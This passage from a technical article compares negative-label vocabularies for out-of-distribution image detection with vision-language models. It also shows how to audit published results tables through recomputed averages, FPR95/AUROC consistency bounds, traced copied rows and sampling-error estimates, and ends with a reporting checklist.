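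EOE has three prompts for generating names. The far-OOD prompt is for things that look like the broad categories in the list but are unrelated to them. The near-OOD prompt is for visually similar categories from different domains. The fine-grained prompt is for "distinct object species" missing from the list. Rozumnyi and colleagues requested 500 names each time.

*NegAS* (2026), a method for finding and labeling objects in a picture, uses a language model to propose negative labels and keeps those with the lowest minimum similarity to the ID names. As described, this rule checks only the ID name least similar to each candidate, so a synonym of "beagle" could pass because it is very unlike "violin".

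Rozumnyi and colleagues instead gave GPT-5.4 each ID class name and asked for 20 categories that people could easily confuse with it in a photograph. Suitable answers include the Dutch shepherd and the Bohemian shepherd for a German shepherd, but not "dog", and a ticket kiosk for a cash machine. After removing ImageNet-1K names and their WordNet synonyms, they had about 19,600 negative labels, which they call siblings.

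This approach assumes that the unknown images show near neighbors of individual ID classes. Asking class by class also spreads the names across all 1,000 classes, whereas a single request for 500 names can't provide even one neighbor for each.

### The experiment on Fi-ImageNet-1K

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the vocabularies on their 655 mislabeled validation images, using the eight vision-language models from their closed-vocabulary test. The names-only row repeats each model's best result from that test. For WordNet, they used NegLabel's selection but kept 5,000 words instead of 10,000. The EOE results are averages over 30 generated lists, and the sibling results over ten.

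| FPR95 (%) | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP2-g | Mean of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best names-only score | 87.0 | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| WordNet | 80.2 | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| EOE, fine-grained prompt | 79.7 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| Siblings | 73.4 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| WordNet and siblings | 71.7 | 51.2 | 58.8 |
| True labels of the OOD images | 33.6 | 6.0 | 13.8 |

WordNet helps six of the eight models and makes the other two worse. Siblings beat both WordNet and EOE for every model. On average, a detector accepts about 510 of the 655 unknown images with the best names-only score and 384 with siblings. SigLIP2-g with siblings also does better than the best supervised classifier, whose result was 64.4%.

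Rozumnyi and colleagues attribute the siblings' advantage over WordNet to the kind of names rather than their number. Their results support this, since combining the siblings with 20,000 WordNet words instead of 5,000 raises FPR95 to 62.8%. The comparison with EOE is less clear. EOE had 500 names and there were about 19,600 siblings, so the size of the list could matter as well as the wording of the request.

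The last row uses the 522 correct names of the unknown objects as negative labels. This is the strongest form of Fort and colleagues' assumption. This method can't serve as a detector because the names come from the test's answers, which a user wouldn't have. The list also omits the thousands of irrelevant names in a real vocabulary, any of which could match an ID image by chance.

The result estimates what the models could achieve with better names. Their image vectors contain enough information to separate most of these unknowns from the ID classes, and missing names cause most of the errors. Using siblings gains 19.2 of the 64.0 points between the best names-only score and the score with the true labels, or about 30%.

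Rozumnyi and colleagues call the figure an empirical lower bound, though better wording or several names per object could still lower FPR95. The annotators selected nameable images with GPT-5.4's help, which somewhat favors this kind of method.

The true-label result is harder to interpret on a contaminated test set. On SSB-hard, the FPR95 with true labels is 22.9%, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found an ID object in 41.6% of the images they inspected. If that share holds for the whole set, the detectors reject at least 45% of the images with ID objects, even if they reject every true OOD image. For example, a "police dog" label can make a detector reject a German shepherd. Part of the low FPR95 then comes from reproducing the benchmark's mistakes.

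### No vocabulary is best everywhere

Rozumnyi and colleagues ran the same vocabularies on other test sets. Every figure in this table is a mean over the eight models:

| FPR95 (%) | MCM | WordNet | Siblings | Both | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 41.8 | 1.2 | 40.4 | 5.2 | not available |
| Places | 58.7 | 47.7 | 73.4 | 63.1 | not available |
| Textures | 55.3 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
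| NINCO | 60.9 | 44.9 | 50.4 | 40.7 | 5.3 |
| SSB-hard | 78.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 22.9 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 65.7 | 66.3 | 55.5 | 53.6 | 17.0 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1K | 79.7 | 74.6 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 13.8 |

On iNaturalist, names from WordNet give nearly perfect results, while sibling names barely improve on MCM. A list of siblings of ImageNet-1K classes will contain few wild plants, because few of the classes are wild plants. On ImageNet-OOD, sibling names beat WordNet names by 10.8 points, and WordNet names do slightly worse than MCM.

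The ImageNet-OOD result shows a weakness in how NegLabel selects words. The dataset's classes are all WordNet concepts, so the 79,403 candidates should include a name for almost every one. FPR95 is 17.0% with the true labels but 66.3% with the 5,000 words that NegLabel keeps. The selection rule probably discards many of the correct names because they are too close to ID names, even though hard OOD detection requires such names.

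Negative labels can also make detection worse. On Textures, MCM beats all three mined vocabularies. On Places, sibling labels raise FPR95 by 14.7 points over MCM. This can happen when ID images match some of the added names, which lowers the images' scores, so the tester has to lower the threshold λ.

Over these sets and seven others, excluding Fi-ImageNet-1K, the combined vocabulary has the lowest mean FPR95, at 46.8%. WordNet is close at 47.2%, and siblings reach 58.3%. The combined vocabulary is a reasonable starting point for someone who doesn't know what unknown images to expect, but there is good reason to try siblings first if most are expected to be close relatives of the ID classes.

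### Different lists from the same prompt

A language model can return a different list of names each time, and EOE's results vary greatly with the list. With the fine-grained prompt on Fi-ImageNet-1K, the standard deviation of the results across generated lists is 7.8 percentage points. If the results follow a normal distribution, about one list in nine does worse than MCM.

A researcher who generated five lists and reported only the best would get about 61% on average, compared with the true mean of 70.2%, an apparent gain of nine points from selection alone. Sibling lists vary much less, with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.5 points, perhaps because each covers every ID class.

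Most of EOE's variation comes from the hardest images. The standard deviation is 15.8 points on the 358 close siblings of the originally labeled class and 3.8 points on the other images. Mean FPR95 on the close siblings also depends on the prompt. It is 71.4% with the fine-grained prompt, 85.2% with the far-OOD prompt, and 94.9% with the near-OOD prompt, which is about what random scores would give. On Places, the near-OOD prompt does better than the fine-grained one, with 54.4% compared to 66.9%.

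### Tuning a vocabulary to a benchmark

These differences make it easy to fit a vocabulary to a particular test. Jiang and colleagues compared settings on the same four OOD sets that they used for their main result. The phrase around each name had the largest effect of the choices they could easily have made differently:

| Text given to CLIP | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| "The nice {label}." | 25.40 |
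| The label alone | 28.34 |
| "A good photo of a {label}." | 32.65 |
| "A photo of a {label}." | 36.78 |
| "A dark photo of a {label}." | 54.00 |

NegLabel uses the prompt "The nice {label}." With "A photo of a {label}.", it would still beat MCM's 43.93% but would lose to CLIPN's 31.10%. The chosen prompt may work just as well on other images, but results on these four sets can't show that, because the same sets were used to help choose it.

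NegLabel's results also depend on the source of the words. With English Wikipedia titles instead of WordNet, its average FPR95 is 47.78%, worse than MCM's. FPR95 also changes abruptly with temperature, rising from 25.40% at 0.01 to 58.93% at about 0.025, then falling to 27.05% at about 0.032. This jump is unexplained, so anyone who changes the temperature should rerun the test instead of relying on these figures.

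Rozumnyi and colleagues also chose some settings using Fi-ImageNet-1K itself. They set the WordNet list to 5,000 words because that suited the eight models on this test, and they used the EOE prompt that did best on it. They chose 20 siblings per class after seeing that results leveled off between 20 and 40. On NINCO, results kept improving up to 60 siblings, where FPR95 was 40.6%.

The number of siblings can't explain their lead on Fi-ImageNet-1K, because keeping all the generated candidates, about 74 per class, raises FPR95 only to 60.9%. The bigger concern is that the prompt is designed to produce categories just outside each class boundary, and Fi-ImageNet-1K consists of images that people judged to be outside such a boundary.

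A tester can limit this risk by developing the vocabulary on one set of unknown classes and testing it on another with no classes in common. The tester should fix the word source, prompt, list size and temperature before the final test. If a language model generates the names, the tester should generate several lists, report the mean and spread of the results, and publish every list, because the same prompt may give different names after the model changes.

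Ding and Pang go further and keep the true OOD class names out of their outlier list. This tests whether a method can reject classes nobody anticipated, but it is stricter than many real uses, where some of the guessed names will be right. Running the test with and without the matching names would show how much a detector depends on having the right names.

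## Checking a published table of results

A reader can find many errors in a results table with only a calculator, and more by comparing the table with the papers it cites. The NegPrompt tables are a good example because they combine new results with rows copied from earlier work. Every doubtful number below is the same in the preprint and in the version Li and colleagues published at CVPR 2024, so none comes from a faulty copy.

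### Recompute the averages

The two main tables, one for the four conventional OOD sets and one for the four splits of ImageNet-1K, have 13 rows each. Each row gives an average FPR95 and an average AUROC, which makes 52 averages. With results rounded to two decimals, a recomputed average can differ from the printed one by up to 0.01. Five averages differ by more, all in the table for the conventional sets:

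| Average over the conventional sets | Printed (%) | Recomputed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp, FPR95 | 51.68 | 38.94 |
| LoCoOp trained on 10% of classes, AUROC | 90.15 | 91.72 |
| MCM, FPR95 | 42.74 | 41.99 |
| MSP, AUROC | 74.98 | 74.68 |
| MSP, FPR95 | 76.22 | 76.08 |

A mismatch means that either the average or one of the four entries is wrong. If a single entry is wrong, its error is four times the difference, and the size of that error helps show which mistake is more likely. CoOp's FPR95 values are 45.00, 29.81, 40.11 and 40.83, and one of them would have to be about 51 points too low to explain the printed average. If it were the Textures entry, the true value would be 96%, worse than random scores. The average is therefore more likely to be wrong, and Sayem and Ibrahim's figure of 37.27% for CoOp supports this. For MCM, the same calculation gives an error of 3.00 points in one entry,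 which could easily come from a single wrong digit.

Because of the CoOp error, the text overstates NegPrompt's improvement over CoOp. Li and colleagues write that NegPrompt reduces FPR95 by about 28 points, but the recomputed average gives a reduction of about 16. The LoCoOp error also favors NegPrompt, because it makes LoCoOp appear to lose 3.4 points of AUROC instead of 1.8 when trained on fewer classes. The MCM and MSP errors favor the competing methods, so the mistakes look like typos and not a consistent bias.

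Some errors show up only when the same result appears in two places. The last row of the table on NegPrompt's design repeats the detection results of the version trained on 10% of the classes, but gives the accuracy of full training (72.1%) instead of that version's accuracy (71.9%).

### Test whether FPR95 and AUROC can both be right

You can't find a wrong entry by recomputing an average if the authors used that entry to calculate it. A second check is to compare the two measures for a single test set.

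Write f for FPR95. At the threshold λ, the detector rejects 5% of the ID images and accepts a share f of the OOD images. Take any rejected ID image and any accepted OOD image. The ID image scores below λ and the OOD image at or above it, so the pair is in the wrong order. These pairs make up 0.05f of all pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - 0.05\,f$$

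Let f be the FPR95, the fraction of OOD images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Every accepted ID image scores higher than every rejected OOD image, so the AUROC must be at least 0.95(1 − f).

LoCoOp's AUROC on Split-4 exceeds the upper limit. Its FPR95 is 41.44%, so its AUROC can be at most 1 − 0.05 × 0.4144, or 97.93%, but the table gives 98.83%. At the FPR95 threshold, the detector rejects 250 of the 5,000 ID images and accepts 18,648 of the 45,000 OOD images. Every rejected ID image is ranked below every accepted OOD image, which puts about 4.66 million pairs in the wrong order, whereas an AUROC of 98.83% corresponds to only 2.63 million.

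Averaging over three runs can't explain the conflict, because a limit that holds in each run also holds for the averages. A different choice of positive class can't explain it either, because the same argument gives the same limit if f is instead the share of ID images rejected when the detector rejects 95% of OOD images.

The check doesn't show which number is wrong. If LoCoOp's AUROC is right, its FPR95 can be at most 23.4%. CLIPN has the same AUROC on this split and an FPR95 of 4.68%, which suggests that LoCoOp's FPR95 is wrong. But LoCoOp trained on 10% of the classes has an FPR95 of 48.72% and an AUROC of 82.41%, which would fit better with an error in the AUROC. Until someone reruns the test, it is safest to leave LoCoOp out of comparisons on Split-4 and to ignore its average over the splits.

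No other entry in the NegPrompt tables breaks either limit. This is only limited evidence that the entries are correct, because the upper limit on AUROC never falls below 95%, so an AUROC of 94% is compatible with almost any FPR95.

### Look for repeated numbers

Two results that should be unrelated sometimes match to the last digit. In the NegPrompt tables, this happens twice for the same pair of columns:

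| FPR95 (%) | SUN, all ImageNet-1K classes as ID | Split-3 |
|---|---|---|
| NegPrompt, trained on all classes | 22.89 | 22.89 |
| NegPrompt, trained on 10% of classes | 26.92 | 26.92 |

The two tests use different ID classes and different OOD images, and their AUROC values do differ (95.55% and 93.89% in the first row). If each FPR95 were equally likely to take any value in a 10-point range, which contains about 1,000 values at two decimals, the chance that two given columns match in both rows would be about one in a million, or 16 in a million over all 16 pairings of a conventional set with a split.

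A copying mistake between the tables is therefore more likely than coincidence, but we can't tell from the tables which column is right. Both sets of averages agree with the printed entries, and both pairs of values are within the AUROC limits. This matters most for Split-3, where NegPrompt has its only large lead over energy on the splits. Its AUROC there is still higher than energy's (93.89% against 90.65%), so NegPrompt may well be better on this split even if its FPR95 is wrong.

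### Trace the copied rows

The NegPrompt table for the conventional sets marks most of its baselines as taken from the CLIPN and LoCoOp papers. Comparing these rows with their sources explains three of the mismatched averages. MCM's FPR95 on SUN is 34.59% in the NegPrompt table but 37.59% in both the original MCM paper and the CLIPN paper. The copied average of 42.74% is correct if the SUN value is 37.59%. For MSP, the CLIPN paper gives an FPR95 of 79.72% on Places and an average AUROC of 74.68%, while the NegPrompt table has 79.12% and 74.98%.

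Checking that the digits match is not enough, because one method name can cover several set-ups. Ming and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image features, scored it with energy, and got an average FPR95 of 35.92%. Wang and colleagues report 54.80% for energy with the same image encoder architecture, which is the figure in the NegPrompt table. NegPrompt leads energy by 31.8 points using Wang and colleagues' figure, but by 12.9 using Ming and colleagues'.

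The CLIPN paper may help explain the difference. Wang and colleagues describe how to build a classifier from the text features of the class names, and they present their comparison as zero-shot detection, so the copied energy row probably needs no ID images. The paper doesn't show how Li and colleagues ran energy on the four splits, because those results are their own.

If the MSP row also uses class names, its formula is the same as MCM's. But MSP averages 76.22% and MCM 42.74%. This gap of more than 33 points must then come from differences in the temperature, the model weights or the wording of the prompts. It is much larger than most differences between methods in the table.

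ODIN's average FPR95 is 47.75% in the NegPrompt table but 90.23% in the CLIPN paper. The NegPrompt row must have a different source, presumably the LoCoOp paper, and a reader needs to find that source before comparing ODIN with the rows above it.

The rows of a table may also use different weights. For example, MCM uses the original CLIP weights, while CLIPN starts from LAION-2B weights. The main text of the NegPrompt paper says only that its CLIP-B/16 comes from OpenCLIP, a software library. That doesn't identify the weights, because OpenCLIP also provides OpenAI's original ones, according to Rozumnyi and colleagues. The front page of NegPrompt's code doesn't name the weights either.

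Classification accuracy can help check a table of results. The NegPrompt paper gives 67.0% for both MCM and CLIPN. Ming and colleagues report 73.28% for the larger CLIP model, 6.27 points above the smaller one, so the smaller one reached 67.01%. The 67.0% figure therefore matches the original CLIP weights and may be wrong for CLIPN.

### Estimate the sampling error

A difference between two detectors may depend on which images happened to be in the test. If a detector accepts a share p of n OOD images, the standard error of FPR95 is

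$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% margin is about twice that. The standard error is largest at p = 0.5. For the 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1K, it is then 1.95 points, so the margin is always below 3.9 points. The table applies the formula to the best results with the classifier EVA02-L:

| Test set | OOD images | FPR95 (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 33.1 | ±0.4 |
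| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9 | ±1.0 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1K | 655 | 65.0 | ±3.7 |
| SSB-hard, cleaned sample | 208 | 24.0 | ±5.8 |

Rozumnyi and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 other OOD sets. For each set, the average FPR95 over the subsets was within 0.13 points of the result on the full set, and the spread closely matched the formula. A small test set therefore makes FPR95 less precise but does not bias it.

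When two detectors are run on the same images, judging whether one is better requires knowing how many images exactly one of them gets wrong, which their separate margins of error don't show. On Split-2, energy accepts 231 of the 2,750 OOD images and NegPrompt about 209. If NegPrompt rejects 22 images that energy accepts and they agree on all the others, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But if NegPrompt rejects 111 images that energy accepts, and energy rejects 89 that NegPrompt accepts, they disagree on 200 images and the difference of 22 is only about 1.6 standard errors (22/√200). Published tables almost never include this count, but anyone with the scores for each image can compute it.

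The formula covers only the error from sampling OOD images. Other sources of error, such as the choice of classes, can be larger. Wang and colleagues divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into known and unknown in five ways. FPR95 was 68.68% for MSP, with a spread of ±8.86 points, and 53.21% for CLIPN, with a spread of ±2.53 points. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so image sampling alone would give a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

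NINCO has the same problem, since its 5,879 images come from only 64 classes. If FPR95 varies between classes with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error for a new selection of similar classes is 25/√64, or about 3.1 points, and the margin is about ±6 points instead of ±1. Fi-ImageNet-1K is less affected because its 655 images cover 522 classes.

Training also adds variation. The NegPrompt tables don't give the spread between runs, so a reader can't tell how much of a one-point lead comes from random seeds.

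The threshold also has sampling error. With the 1,500 ID images in Split-2, the true share of ID images accepted should be within 1.1 points of 95%. If each extra point of ID acceptance raises the false positive rate by three points, this error alone adds about ±3.3 points of uncertainty to FPR95.

### Ask who picked the winner, and on which images

Trying many detectors and reporting the best one makes that detector look better than it is. Suppose 21 detectors are equally good and their measured FPR95 values differ only by independent sampling errors. The lowest of the 21 values will then be about 1.9 standard errors below the true value on average, or 3.5 points for Fi-ImageNet-1K. Real detectors make many of the same mistakes on the same images, so the actual bias is smaller. Still, with EVA02-L, 11 of the 21 detectors have an FPR95 between 65.0% and 67.9%, and a different sample of images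 could easily change their order.

Picking the best detector separately for each test set also distorts comparisons between the sets. With this method, EVA02-L's FPR95 is 16.8 points higher on Fi-ImageNet-1K than on the next hardest set, IN-1K-OOD. With relative Mahalanobis++ on both sets, Rozumnyi and colleagues find a gap of 12.0 points. Fi-ImageNet-1K is still harder, but more than a quarter of the 16.8-point gap came from switching detectors.

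The direction of the bias also matters. Rozumnyi and colleagues extended their comparison to 30 classifiers, each paired with 21 detectors, and the lowest FPR95 among the 630 combinations on Fi-ImageNet-1K was still 64.4%. Picking the minimum favors the detectors, so it can't be why the benchmark looks hard. The same number would be much weaker evidence for the merits of the winning detector.

As with vocabularies, the remedy is to choose the detector on one set of unknown classes and report its results on another. The same applies to choosing when to stop training. For CLIPN, Wang and colleagues tested the model from the last epoch instead of looking for the epoch with the best test result.

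A method can have the best average even if it wins on only one test set. Recomputing the averages with one set removed at a time shows whether this is the case. Without Split-3, NegPrompt's average lead over energy on the splits shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.6, so the lead depends heavily on the Split-3 result, which also appears in the SUN column.

### A reporting checklist

A paper that gives the following information allows readers to make these checks and repeat the test:

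- The lists of ID and OOD classes, with the details recommended earlier for recording a split.
- The exact model weights, since an architecture name is not enough. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested two versions of the same ViT-B, and the best FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1K was 79.7% for the one trained only on ImageNet-1K and 69.0% for the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K.
- The complete vocabulary of a vision-language model, including class names, prompt templates, negative labels and temperature. This includes every list that a language model generated.
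- The contamination status of each OOD set. Readers need to know whether people checked the images for ID objects, how many images they checked, and how the detector does on the cleaned images alone.
- FPR95 and AUROC for every test set and split, with the number of images, the class treated as positive, and the spread over training runs.
- ID classification accuracy for the same weights and prompts that produced the detection results.
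- The origin of every row, meaning whether the authors ran the method or copied the figures, and from which paper. For their own runs, they should also say which images they used to choose the detector and its settings.
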